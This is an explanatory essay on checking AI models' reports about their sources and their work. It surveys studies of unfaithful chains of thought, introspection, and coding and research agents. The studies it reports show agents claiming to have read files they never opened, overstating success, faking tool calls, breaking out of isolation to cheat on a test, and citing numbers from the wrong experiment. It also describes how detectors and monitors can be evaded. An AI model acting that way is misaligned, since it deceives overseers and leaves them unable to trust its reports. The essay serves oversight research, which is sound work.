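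When the document and the model's memory agree, nobody has a good method for telling which one an answer came from. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) tested methods for tracing an answer to parts of the context and found that they separated the two sources little better than chance. Both may contribute to the same answer, so there may be no single source to find. The clinic needs to know whether the model will follow a revised guideline. It could test this by changing the dose in a copy of the guideline and seeing whether the answer changes, as researchers did with altered pictures of animals. If the model still gives the old dose, it was not relying on the document. If it gives the new one, it will probably follow a real revision too.

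### An argument that text is never enough

In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) argue more generally that an overseer who sees only a model's text cannot reliably distinguish grounded answers from plausible fabrications, however capable the model is. They offer two theorems to support this.

The first concerns a model that receives only a question. In their example, the question is what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. An honest model states the conclusion in world A, where the study exists, and declines to answer in world B, where it doesn't. Honesty here means responding correctly with a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is less than one half.

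1. The model's probabilities depend only on the question. The question is the same in both worlds, so the probabilities are too.
2. Honesty in world A requires P(correct answer) ≥ 1 − ε.
3. Honesty in world B requires P(declining) ≥ 1 − ε.
4. No response does both, so the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1. But together they come to at least 2(1 − ε), which is more than 1 when ε < 0.5.

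With ε = 0.1, for instance, the model would have to answer at least 90% of the time and decline at least 90% of the time.

The proof is correct, but it doesn't involve an overseer. It shows that a model can't respond differently to two situations if nothing it has received distinguishes them, which is equally true of a person. Step 1 fails if the model's input differs between the worlds. An X-ray model receives one image if the patient has an opacity and a different image if not, so the theorem doesn't prevent it from reporting both cases honestly. Training can also distinguish the worlds, because the training data might mention the study if Dr. Yamamoto published it.

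Mason and Anand say the theorem still holds for a system that looks things up, as long as it passes on only text. Their proof doesn't support this, because hiding the documents from the overseer doesn't hide them from the model. They later accept that a model with documents could behave differently in the two worlds, and their second theorem concerns whether training could teach it to do so.

In this theorem, a supervisor rewards the model's responses. She sees the question and the response, and she can check the response only if that takes no more resources than she has. The theorem assumes that some plausible response would take too many resources to check in either world, and that this response may be correct in world A but is a fabrication in world B.

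1. The supervisor sees the same question and the same unchecked response in both worlds.
2. Her reward depends only on what she sees, so it is the same in both.
3. Training adjusts the model according to what she sees and the reward she gives, so it makes the same adjustment in both.
4. Honesty requires the model to give this response in world A and decline in world B.
5. Identical adjustments can't teach it to behave differently, so it can't learn to be honest here.

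A computer has checked the proof up to step 3, but Mason and Anand argue for step 5 informally. The checked proof assumes that the adjustment depends only on what the supervisor sees. In common training methods, the adjustment also depends on the documents the model received, which can differ between the worlds.

Even if we grant step 3, step 5 applies to one response in isolation, whereas a model uses the same weights for every question. A supervisor could check a thousand easy citations and reward the model for answering when its documents support the answer and declining when they don't. The model might then apply the same rule to a citation that isn't practical for her to check. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but experiments would have to show whether it happens. There is reason for caution, because a model that Ahmed and colleagues trained to decline questions about blank images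 still answered questions about wrong images.

If the overseer also has the input record, she sees the question, the documents and the response, so she can tell the two worlds apart if the documents differ. If the response quotes a document, software can find the quotation with almost no effort, and the assumption that checking takes too much effort fails. The assumption may still hold for a faint opacity, which takes a radiologist's time to confirm, and for claims from parametric knowledge, because the input record contains nothing to check them against. Mason and Anand exclude systems that pass on records of what they retrieved, so their argument is best read as a reason to keep such records.

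The argument is right that an overseer can't distinguish two cases that look exactly the same to her, because what she sees is equally likely in both. Mason and Anand add that using a chain of judges doesn't help if each sees only what the previous one passes on. This is true of information about the particular case, but a second judge may already know something relevant, such as that Dr. Yamamoto doesn't exist.

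### Asking how confident the model is

Mason and Anand also asked models from four families how confident they were in their answers. Stated confidence was misleading, with an AUC of 0.28 to 0.36 for telling correct answers from fabrications. This means that in a random pair of one correct answer and one fabrication, the fabrication had the higher stated confidence roughly 64% to 72% of the time. Mason and Anand give few details of how they collected these ratings, and the models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

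If the result holds, it counts against their conclusion that text can't carry the necessary information. An overseer who treated high confidence as a warning would achieve an AUC of 0.64 to 0.72, not far below the 0.757 they obtained from their preferred signal, the entropy of the model's probabilities for each next token. But she would have to test each model first, because the reversed rule would mislead her about a model whose high confidence was a good sign. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues were optimistic in their 2022 paper, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, though they studied different models with different methods.

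Entropy helped to choose which answers to check. With no checks, 75.8% of the responses were acceptable. Checking the most suspicious 30% raised this to 90.2% when responses were ranked by entropy and to 87.6% when they were ranked by length. Length can be measured from the text alone, so access to the model's internals added 2.6 percentage points. For citations, entropy was misleading because it was lower for invented references than for real ones.

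### Whether models can report what moved them

An overseer may want to know what led a model to its conclusion, as well as where a fact came from. If an X-ray model reports pneumonia, she may ask whether it based that on the image or on the words "suspected pneumonia" in the referral. If the model wrote a chain of thought, she would naturally read it as an account of what led to the diagnosis.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's stated reasoning can leave out the main influence on its answer. They gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern and instead defended the answer on other grounds. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints in questions and measured how often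 reasoning models mentioned a hint they had followed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and the rates may differ for current models.

The researchers didn't have to trust the model's account in these experiments. They changed the pattern or the hint, saw that this affected the answers, and then checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Similarly, if a hospital's model gives a different diagnosis without the referral note, but its reasoning with the note discusses only the lung, the reasoning has left out the note's influence. Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) changed the reasoning itself, for example by cutting it short or inserting a mistake. On some tasks the answer usually stayed the same, which suggests that the written reasoning had not determined it.

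A model's account of where its answer came from can nevertheless be connected to how it produced the answer. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) asked four models simple factual questions, each with a one-sentence document, then asked whether the answer had come from the document or from the model's own knowledge. For example, a model asked for the capital of France would answer "Paris" whether the document stated this or was about snow, but it would credit the document in the first case and its own knowledge in the second.

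A model could produce such a report by rereading the document after being asked about the source. To test this, the researchers waited until the model had answered, then removed the document's stored internal states or replaced them with those of another document. None of the reports changed, although the models could quote the replacement. The researchers then took two runs with the same question and answer but different documents, and copied the internal states for the question and answer from one run into the other. Every report switched to match the run the states came from. The models therefore based their reports on information left over from producing the answer.

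This doesn't establish that the reports are accurate. Afendulev and colleagues analysed only runs in which the model first gave the answer and report they expected. Their expected reports also don't distinguish between having a supporting document and using it. A model that credits the document for "Paris" might have said "Paris" without it, so the attribution blind spot remains. In the two smaller models, the researchers could also reverse nearly all the reports, without changing the answer, by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in the stored states. An accurate source report therefore needs the right internal state as well as the right answer. If software drops a long document from the conversation and recomputes the states before anyone asks about sources, the information the report relies on may be lost too.

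*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also tested whether models can detect a state that somebody has planted. While a model was running, researchers added the internal pattern for a concept, such as text in all capitals. They had told the model that this might happen and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection about 20% of the time and almost never reported one when there was none. A report of an injected thought was therefore strong evidence of one, but the absence of a report was only weak evidence that nothing had been injected.

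The successful reports were not reliable in every detail. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 correctly detected and named the planted concept, but also described it as "overly intense". The researchers suspect it made up this description, perhaps because the prompt encouraged it, so the report may have mixed a real detection with an invention. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald repeated the experiment on open models and examined a rival explanation for the detections, that a model might notice only that its input looks odd given its altered state, and infer that something is wrong.

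Training can improve detection considerably. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites work by Rivera and Africa, who fine-tuned models to detect such changes with up to 95.5% accuracy and no false alarms. The models named the concept correctly 71.2% of the time, including concepts absent from training. Researchers can score these reports because they know which concept they planted. They have no comparable record of the ordinary influences on a diagnosis, so a developer who wanted to train a model to report those would first have to find them by changing the input and checking whether the answer changes.

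## Checking agents' reports against their logs

An overseer can read a coding agent's log of tool calls and their output to check whether a piece of information reached the agent, but the log doesn't establish how the agent interpreted it.

If an agent claims to have reviewed a folder of 240 files, software can search the agent's log and list the files whose contents never appeared in any tool output. No expert has to judge whether those contents are missing. An X-ray file doesn't allow the same kind of check. The hospital can prove that the model received the image, but it can't tell from the file whether the model took in the right lower lobe.

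Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared three records of 5,851 real coding sessions: the agent's stated plan, its final report, and the log, which the agent doesn't write. The sessions contained 355,942 tool calls, about 65 for each session with a log, which is more than most developers will read. The average report referred to about one action in eleven. That figure understates how much the reports covered, because the researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so a sentence about forty edited files would count as covering one edit. But when they asked a language model to reconstruct the types of action from the report alone, it recovered only about a fifth of the log. Reports from sessions that later needed human correction were no sparser than the rest, so a sparse report isn't a useful warning that a session will need correction.

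A log is good evidence only if the agent can't tamper with it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into Hugging Face's infrastructure while trying to cheat on a test. The agents expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of record-keeping for agents, lists ensuring that a trace is genuine among the field's open problems.

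### One report, claim by claim

In a session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent ran three checks on its changes. The localization check and the build succeeded. The third used Biome, a tool that checks code for errors and bad formatting. The agent told the user "All clean." The Biome part of that report is examined below.

| Part | Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Logged result | Biome printed "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." | The line in the log |
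| Reading of the result | Biome found nothing wrong with the 236 files | The log line, plus a belief about what Biome prints when it finds errors |
| Conclusion | "All clean" | The reading, the other two checks, and the assumption that these checks cover everything that matters |

The logged result was accurate, but the agent misinterpreted it. A later check found a formatting error and showed that Biome can print the same summary line when it has found problems. The agent had also filtered the output to keep only lines containing "Checked", so error messages on other lines would not have appeared in the log.

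A report with only two headings would probably have put "Biome passed" under evidence. That sounds like something the agent read off the screen, but it already includes the mistake. If the agent had quoted the line of output instead, a developer who knew Biome could have caught the error.

### A complete log and a disputed line

Reading a tool's output takes some knowledge of the tool, so people can disagree about whether a claim was read from the output or inferred from it. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported that the command `npm install` had generated package-lock.json. (The command installs the packages a JavaScript project needs, and the file records their exact versions.) The log showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the installation then succeeded in the same folder, but it contained no later listing of the folder to confirm that the file was there.

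The human annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates this file, but FaithDetector, the researchers' automatic checker, flagged it because nobody had confirmed that the file existed. Both verdicts were based on a correct reading of the same log. They differed on whether knowing how npm normally behaves is enough for an agent to report the file as a result.

For both this claim and "Biome found nothing wrong", the agent combined a line of output with a rule about the tool that does not appear in the log. The annotators accepted the npm claim because its rule normally holds, and rejected the Biome claim because its rule is false. But npm's rule has exceptions, since an installation can still succeed when a developer has configured npm not to write the file.

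Whether the claim counts as an observation depends on which philosopher's definition is used. It comes close under Quine's standard, since nearly every JavaScript developer who watched the installation succeed would agree that the file now existed. Kosso's standard makes the answer depend on the question being investigated. Someone testing a login page can safely assume that npm behaved normally, but someone investigating why the lock file keeps disappearing can't. The detector's requirement seems excessive in the first case and right in the second. An agent that doesn't know which kind of reader it has can list the folder with one short command, or write that the installation succeeded and "normally creates" the file.

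### Which step fails most often

Yang and colleagues started with 1,221 passages that other researchers had marked as inaccurate self-reports. They kept cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the claim was wrong or unsupported. They could classify 339 claims by comparing each with the log. For another 56, the records didn't show what had happened.

| Category | Claims | Example |
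|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The agent reported that the number of pending tasks had risen from 6 to 14, but the folder listing showed 10 |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent said a fix was "already on that PR", but the pull request had merged over an hour before the fix existed |
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent raised a default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and promised that the user would see all findings, but the interface still requested 100 |
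| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent blamed one audio component for a silent recording without having ruled out the others |

The counts add up to 350 because some claims fall into more than one category. At most 73 of the 339 claims, or 22%, misreported an observation or credited it to the wrong source. In the others, only the agent's inference was wrong, and it was often drawn from real edits and passing tests. An overseer who only confirmed the logged results would have missed most of these problems.

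The researchers' method of finding claims probably exaggerates this pattern. Users notice when a promised fix doesn't work, but they have less reason to notice a wrong count or a health check that belongs to an older version. After uploading a fix, one agent reported that production was "deployed and healthy", but the health check named an earlier version, and the old process was still running. If the old version had worked well enough, users might not have questioned the report.

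To estimate how common the problem is, the researchers annotated 435 reports from a separate random sample of sessions, whether or not anybody had complained. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57. The sessions came from developers who had chosen to publish their logs, so the rate may differ inside companies.

### Files that agents never opened

Some claims can be checked with almost no interpretation. If an agent writes that it read a file, a reader can look for the file's contents in the log. Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench around such claims. They asked agents to carry out five reviews and report how they had scoped each one. The reviews included a security audit of 100 files, a check of 240 mathematical proofs and a planning exercise with 519 documents. The researchers ran eight proprietary models in their makers' coding tools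 and four open models in Claude Code, with 20 runs per model and task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

Software counted a file as read if even one line unique to that file had appeared in the agent's tool output. By this very lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the runs. A judge model then compared each of these incomplete reviews with the list of unopened files. The agent claimed to have read everything in 52.8% of them, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%. The researchers call the first two kinds misleading, and together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews. The share of misleading reviews ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

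The worst reports made plainly false claims. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Other reports could mislead without saying anything false. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which a reader could easily take to mean that it had reviewed them all. It had compiled them all but had never opened 85 of them. Compiling a file checks that the computer can process it but doesn't show the agent its contents. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 once wrote that it had read 74 proofs line by line and named 113 unread ones as "the main gap in what I'm telling you."

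The researchers had also planted defects in the files, to find out what the unopened files cost the user.

| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |

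Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed defects most often, but their readers knew about the gaps. These rates don't fairly compare honesty with dishonesty, because admissions were more common in the proof review, where defects were harder to find.

These rates shouldn't be applied to agents in general. The researchers chose large, scattered collections because smaller ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. But the files fitted within every proprietary model's context limit, so those agents could have read them all.

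In a further experiment with six models, the researchers required some agents to delegate parts of the review to subagents, which are additional copies of a model working under the first. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of them that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Together, these figures mean that misleading reports fell from about 46% of all runs to about 30%. A user who delegates the work therefore gets fewer misleading reports overall, but has even less reason to trust a report that mentions no gaps.

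A complete log of an agent reading a file doesn't guarantee that the agent took in the contents. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs that approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change. It also stated that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without any. Bruner and Postman's students did something similar when they called a black three of hearts the three of spades. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument instead of checking the written one, but they haven't established this. A log can show that the faulty line reached the model, but an overseer still has to compare the model's description with the line.

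### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Research agents run experiments and write papers containing hundreds of numbers that seem easy to check. In *Into the Unknown*, a public benchmark, nine agents each wrote follow-up papers on fifteen research problems, and only 21 of the 135 submissions passed the integrity review. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of individual numbers and found that most of the unsupported ones were real results in the wrong place, though commentators tend to call failures of integrity review fabrication.

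The researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions, of which 211 were reported results. Annotators could trace 158 of these to the right source. Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 matched a value from a different experiment, metric or run, and 6 had no source in the available files. After correcting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers came from the wrong source.

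One paper reported an error of 0.045 for its proposed method, but in the files this number was the standard deviation of a different run. Another reported the baseline's score, 0.9992, as the new method's. A few matches were probably coincidences. For example, the only match for a multiplier of 1.57 was a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds.

Searching the files for the reported value misses most of these errors. It accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one of the researchers' two samples and 95% in the other, because an agent's files contain so many numbers that almost any value will turn up. When the researchers altered the last digits of reported values, making them certainly wrong, 88% of the altered numbers still matched something in the files. Checking verbatim quotations has a similar weakness, but a quoted sentence usually makes some of its meaning clear, whereas a number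 like 0.045 could be an error or a standard deviation.

### How a checker traces a number to its source

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the words attached to each matching value in the files. If C is the set of meaningful words around the reported number, and E is the set in the matching entry's label and file path, the score is:

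score = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

Suppose the sentence contributes five words and the entry four, and they share three. Together they contain six different words, so the score is 3 / (√6 × √5), or about 0.55. The program requires at least 0.12.

A number could reach that score by chance in a file full of similar results, so the program repeats the calculation with ten slightly different numbers. For 0.4583, these range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The program certifies the original only if none of the ten scores as high. This second test cut the share of altered numbers that the program certified from 18.9% to 1.3%.

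The researchers compared the program with a simple search and with Claude Opus 5.5, which received the same instructions and file entries as the human annotators. The table covers 129 results that the researchers hadn't used for tuning. Annotators had traced 94 of these to the right source.

| Method | Correct numbers accepted (of 94) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 35) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
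| Search for the value | 94 | 33 | 74% |
| Checking program | 51 | 6 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91 | 11 | 89% |
| Program and Claude Opus 5.5 both accept | 51 | 1 | 98% |

The program certified 85 of the 211 results, and 78 of those were right, a precision of 92%. The sample deliberately included many numbers that the program could certify, and in a typical paper it would certify only about 23% of the results. Annotators traced 57% of the uncertified numbers in one sample and 72% in the other to the right source, so an overseer who treated uncertified numbers as false would usually be wrong.

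The program certified 76% of the numbers from one OpenAI agent and 63% from another, but only 8% to 17% from each of the other seven agents. One of those seven, Anthropic's opus-5.5, had done almost as well as the second OpenAI agent in the benchmark's own integrity review. The benchmark's judge, GPT-6 Astra, examined only a few headline numbers in each paper, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that opus-5.5 reports those correctly while much of the rest is hard to trace. Because the judge came from the same company as the two leading agents, they also regraded 30 submissions with Claude Opus 5.5. It ranked OpenAI's agents first too, but passed 12 submissions, compared with 6 for GPT-6 Astra.

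### Detectors that read the whole report

Most claims in a work report aren't numbers, so tracing them to the log takes a language model. FaithDetector, built on GPT-6 Astra, splits a report into claims and checks each against the log for Yang and colleagues' categories of error. They tested it against the same model given a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims. Of the claims FaithDetector flagged, 90.9% were unfaithful, and it caught 87.0% of all unfaithful claims. The figures for the one-sentence request were 78.8% and 59.7%.

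These rates imply that about 480 of the 2,356 claims in the test were unfaithful, and that FaithDetector missed around 63 of them and raised about 42 false alarms. Some of the false alarms, like the npm one, are disagreements about how much an agent may assume. The researchers also warn that their annotations may share the detector's errors.

A weaker model can do much worse. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used Claude Haiku 4.5 to decide whether logs supported claims that simple matching rules couldn't classify, then labeled 99 of these claims by hand. They found 63 unsupported, but the model had accepted 37 of those. They drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. Anyone who buys or builds such a checker should test it on claims that people have already checked against the log.

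Another approach is to organise the evidence so that a person can check it. *LEDGER* (2026) arranges an agent's records as a graph that links each claim to the actions, files and checks behind it, so a reviewer can trace a reported result back to its evidence. Yang and colleagues suggest that each claim should come with the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and whatever remains unverified. Naming the version would have been enough to expose the mistake about the production server. A link to the Biome line would have helped a reader check "All clean" only if they knew what the line meant. The researchers haven't yet tested whether such reports help people make better decisions.

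Yang and colleagues caution that training agents against a detector could teach them to evade it, and that penalising only false claims would favour reports that contain very little information. They propose giving an evaluator three reports on the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious, and checking that it rates the accurate one highest.

### A second report rewarded only for honesty

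Smyth and colleagues suggest that agents overclaim because training rewards work that looks complete, and that an agent may score lower for admitting a gap than for hiding it. OpenAI has tried to change this incentive. Its *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second report, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty. That score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so GPT-5 Thinking isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated.

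The scorer doesn't know whether the model followed its instructions, so a dishonest confession could still earn a high score. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that telling the truth will usually be easier than lying. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so cheating earns more reward. In the confession, a false denial might also fool the scorer half the time. But a model that cheated can point to the line where it did so, and the scorer can easily verify it. If the scorer accepts such an admission more than half the time, honesty earns more reward.

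In one experiment that supports this, the model had to write sentences of exact lengths, and the scorer was bad at counting words. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have twelve words, and the scorer got worse at detecting failures in the main answers. The same scorer also graded the confessions, yet these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

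OpenAI reports that the probability that the model broke an instruction and didn't confess averaged 4.4% across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. As worded, this is a share of all responses, including those in which the model behaved well. The share of misbehaviour it didn't confess to would be higher, at 8.8% if it misbehaved in half of the responses and 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth. The 4.4% figure comes from a small-scale trial that OpenAI calls a proof of concept.

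Most of the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't detect its mistake. Confessions should therefore help most with failures the model can detect. For example, an agent that opened one proof out of 240 has the evidence in its context, but an agent that silently corrected a faulty proof step may sincerely report nothing wrong. Barak and colleagues add that a model may give honest answers only to the questions people think to ask, while a written chain of thought can reveal problems nobody anticipated. When a monitor had to detect whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, confessions often helped it less than the chain of thought did.

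It's also uncertain whether this kind of honesty survives further training. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) describes models' disclosure of failure as unstable under reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outcomes. However, it studied a controlled reporting task and doesn't estimate how common the problem is in use. OpenAI had earlier given its o3 model impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure, to try to reduce its false claims. Smyth and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models released after that work, and 93.6% of the models' incomplete reviews were misleading.

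### What developers report about their own models

AI companies now measure this behaviour and publish some results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and risks. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores the Claude 5 models on "false completion claims" in their cards, and warns in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviours found in its coding sessions.

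According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's card of June 2026 gives a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. The improvement doesn't extend to every kind of report. In OverclaimBench, Fable 5 misled the user in 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises another part of the card, in which Anthropic examined 886 sessions of internal use. Anthropic found Mythos 5 skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. It has since reported that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often follows system prompts that ask it to lie. Following such prompts is a different failure from overclaiming, which the agents in OverclaimBench did without any such instruction.

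OpenAI also tests whether models disclose what stopped them. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes tests called "Coding Deception" and "Broken Search Tool", and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has a section on "Blocker Deception".

Checking each claim in a report may never reveal an obstacle that the agent left out. The log usually contains a trace of the obstacle, such as an error message for a missing file. To find it, the overseer has to start from the log, listing the errors and checking whether the report mentions each one that affected the result.

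## How much weight separated evidence should carry

After checking a report as far as she can, an overseer still has to combine it with whatever else she knows about the case. Even if every sentence in the report is true, she can go wrong at this step by treating an interpreted report as raw observation.

### Counting the note twice

Suppose a physician's note about fever and a cough puts the odds of pneumonia at 4 to 1, or 80%. The X-ray is weaker evidence. Taken alone, it has a likelihood ratio of 2, so an image like this is twice as probable if the patient has pneumonia as if he doesn't. The correct odds are 4 × 2, or 8 to 1, which is 89%. (These figures are invented.)

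The hospital's model reads the note as well as the image, so it also arrives at 8 to 1. But it reports this under "findings", as if it came from the image alone. The overseer therefore multiplies the note's 4 by the image's supposed 8 and gets 32 to 1, or 97%. She has counted the note twice, along with anything else the model's odds already reflected, such as how common pneumonia is at that time of year.

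If O is the odds before the image and L is the image's likelihood ratio, the correct odds are O × L. Her odds are O × (O × L), or O² × L, so they are off by a factor of O, which depends on the note and not on the image.

| Odds from the note | Likelihood ratio of the image | Correct result | Result when the overseer counts the note twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 2 | 8 to 1 (89%) | 32 to 1 (97%) |
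| 4 to 1 | 1 (uninformative) | 4 to 1 (80%) | 16 to 1 (94%) |
| 1 to 4 | 2 | 1 to 2 (33%) | 1 to 8 (11%) |

In the last row the note counts against pneumonia, and the error leads her to dismiss a patient who has a one-in-three chance of being ill.

The overseer would have been right to adopt the model's 8 to 1 and stop there. If she knew that the model had taken 4 to 1 from the note, she could also divide by 4 to recover the image's own contribution. But a model usually writes something like "opacity consistent with pneumonia", and she can't tell from that how much the note contributed. It is easier to get the description from a session that never receives the note.

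### Isolating what an experience adds

Philosophers have tried to state exactly what an observation contributes, apart from what the observer believed beforehand. The standard Bayesian rule, conditionalization, covers a person who becomes certain of some statement E. Her new probability for any hypothesis H is the probability she previously gave H on the assumption that E is true. But a radiologist who looks at a faint patch may not become certain that it is an opacity. In 1965 Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for uncertain evidence:

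new P(H) = P(H | E) × new P(E) + P(H | not E) × new P(not E)

Suppose a radiologist thinks the probability of pneumonia is 70% if there is an opacity and 10% if there isn't, and after looking at the film she is 80% sure there is one. Her probability for pneumonia should then be 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 58%. This calculation separates observation from inference. The 80% is supposed to come from looking at the film, while the 70% and 10% come from what she already believed.

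Hartry Field objected in 1978 that a figure like the 80% already contains the observer's prior opinion. If the radiologist had expected a clear lung, the same look would have left her less sure. Field proposed describing the experience by how much it multiplies the odds, a quantity known as the Bayes factor:

Bayes factor = new odds of E / old odds of E

If she started at 50% and ended at 80%, her odds rose from 1 to 4, a factor of 4. A colleague who started at 20% should multiply his odds of 0.25 by the same factor, which brings him to 50%. If he copied her 80%, he would take on her starting opinion along with her observation. The overseer made this mistake with the model's odds of 8 to 1. Those odds had risen from 4 to 1, so the factor the overseer needed was 2. When the evidence is a definite statement, the Bayes factor equals the likelihood ratio.

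Field's proposal fails in a different way. It assigns each experience a single factor, whatever else the person believes, but Weisberg's *Commutativity or Holism?* shows that the factor should depend on those beliefs. Suppose someone sees what looks like a red jellybean, and his probability that it is red rises from 10% to 90%, which multiplies the odds by 81. If he had already noticed that the lamps in the room were tinted red, the same experience should have left his probability at 10%, a factor of 1.

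Weisberg traces the problem to Jeffrey's rule, which never changes probabilities conditional on E or on its negation.

1. Before anyone looks, the lamps carry no information about the colour of the bean. Red lamps are therefore equally probable whether the bean is red or not.
2. The look raises the probability that the bean is red. Under Jeffrey's rule, the probability of red lamps given a red bean stays the same, and so does their probability given a bean of another colour.
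3. Red lamps are therefore still equally probable in both cases, so discovering them can't lower the probability that the bean is red.

A person who follows the rule and notices the lamps afterwards stays at 90%. A radiologist who followed the same rule would stay just as sure of the opacity after learning that the X-ray machine had been producing pale patches all morning.

Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies that Weisberg applied the rule to the wrong set of possibilities. One could instead let the look change the probabilities of all four combinations of bean colour and lamp colour. That gives sensible answers, but Weisberg had already objected that in moves of this kind the choice of inputs, rather than the rule, determines the answer. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, denies that there is a problem,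 while J. Dmitri Gallow accepts that there is one and proposes a new rule for evidence that depends on theory. The dispute is mostly about how to write the rule, since Wagner and Gallow both want the discovery about the lamps to count.

An overseer may have difficulty using a model's factor because one observer's factor may be wrong for another. The blog post *Bayes factors* gives the example of a tablecloth that looks blue, or perhaps green, when glimpsed in a dim room. Someone who knows nothing else about it might go from 20% to 60% that it is blue, a factor of 6 (the post gives 8, an arithmetic slip). Someone taking a fifth look would hardly change her mind, so her factor is about 1. Someone with reason to think the light makes green things look blue might drop from 20% to 10%, a factor of 0.44. Jeffrey had suggested that other people could use an observer's factor if they accept her response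 to her experience, but the post argues that people hardly ever accept one another's responses in the sense this requires. To use the model's factor of 2, the overseer also needs to know what the model assumed about the machine, the patient and any earlier reading of the same film.

### Reporting a ratio instead of a verdict

Forensic laboratories have built a reporting practice on this idea. The examiner states how much more probable the findings are under one hypothesis than under another, and the court supplies the odds. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) describes an effort to introduce the practice in nearly sixty European laboratories. Slides from NIST, the US standards agency, describe the examiner's task under this guideline as "assessing the value of the findings, not opining on the competing propositions".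 The institute has used the practice since 2010, and its examiners usually put the ratio into words, such as "much more probable". DNA laboratories in North America have their own version in SWGDAM's *Guidelines for Reporting Likelihood Ratios* (2025).

The hospital's model did the opposite when it reported 8 to 1. If it had followed the forensic practice, it would have reported a ratio of 2, and the overseer could have multiplied that by the note's 4 without counting anything twice.

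A ratio can also lead readers into what lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic Science Activities* (2026), guidance for England and Wales, warns that a finding can be more probable under one hypothesis without that hypothesis being the more probable one. If the odds of pneumonia were 1 to 100 beforehand, a ratio of 2 raises them to 1 to 50, not to 2 to 1. The guidance also requires experts to disclose the background information they used, which partly addresses Weisberg's point about the lamps. It separates factual reports from opinions as well, so that "I found none of the material" is a fact but "None of the material was present" may not be.

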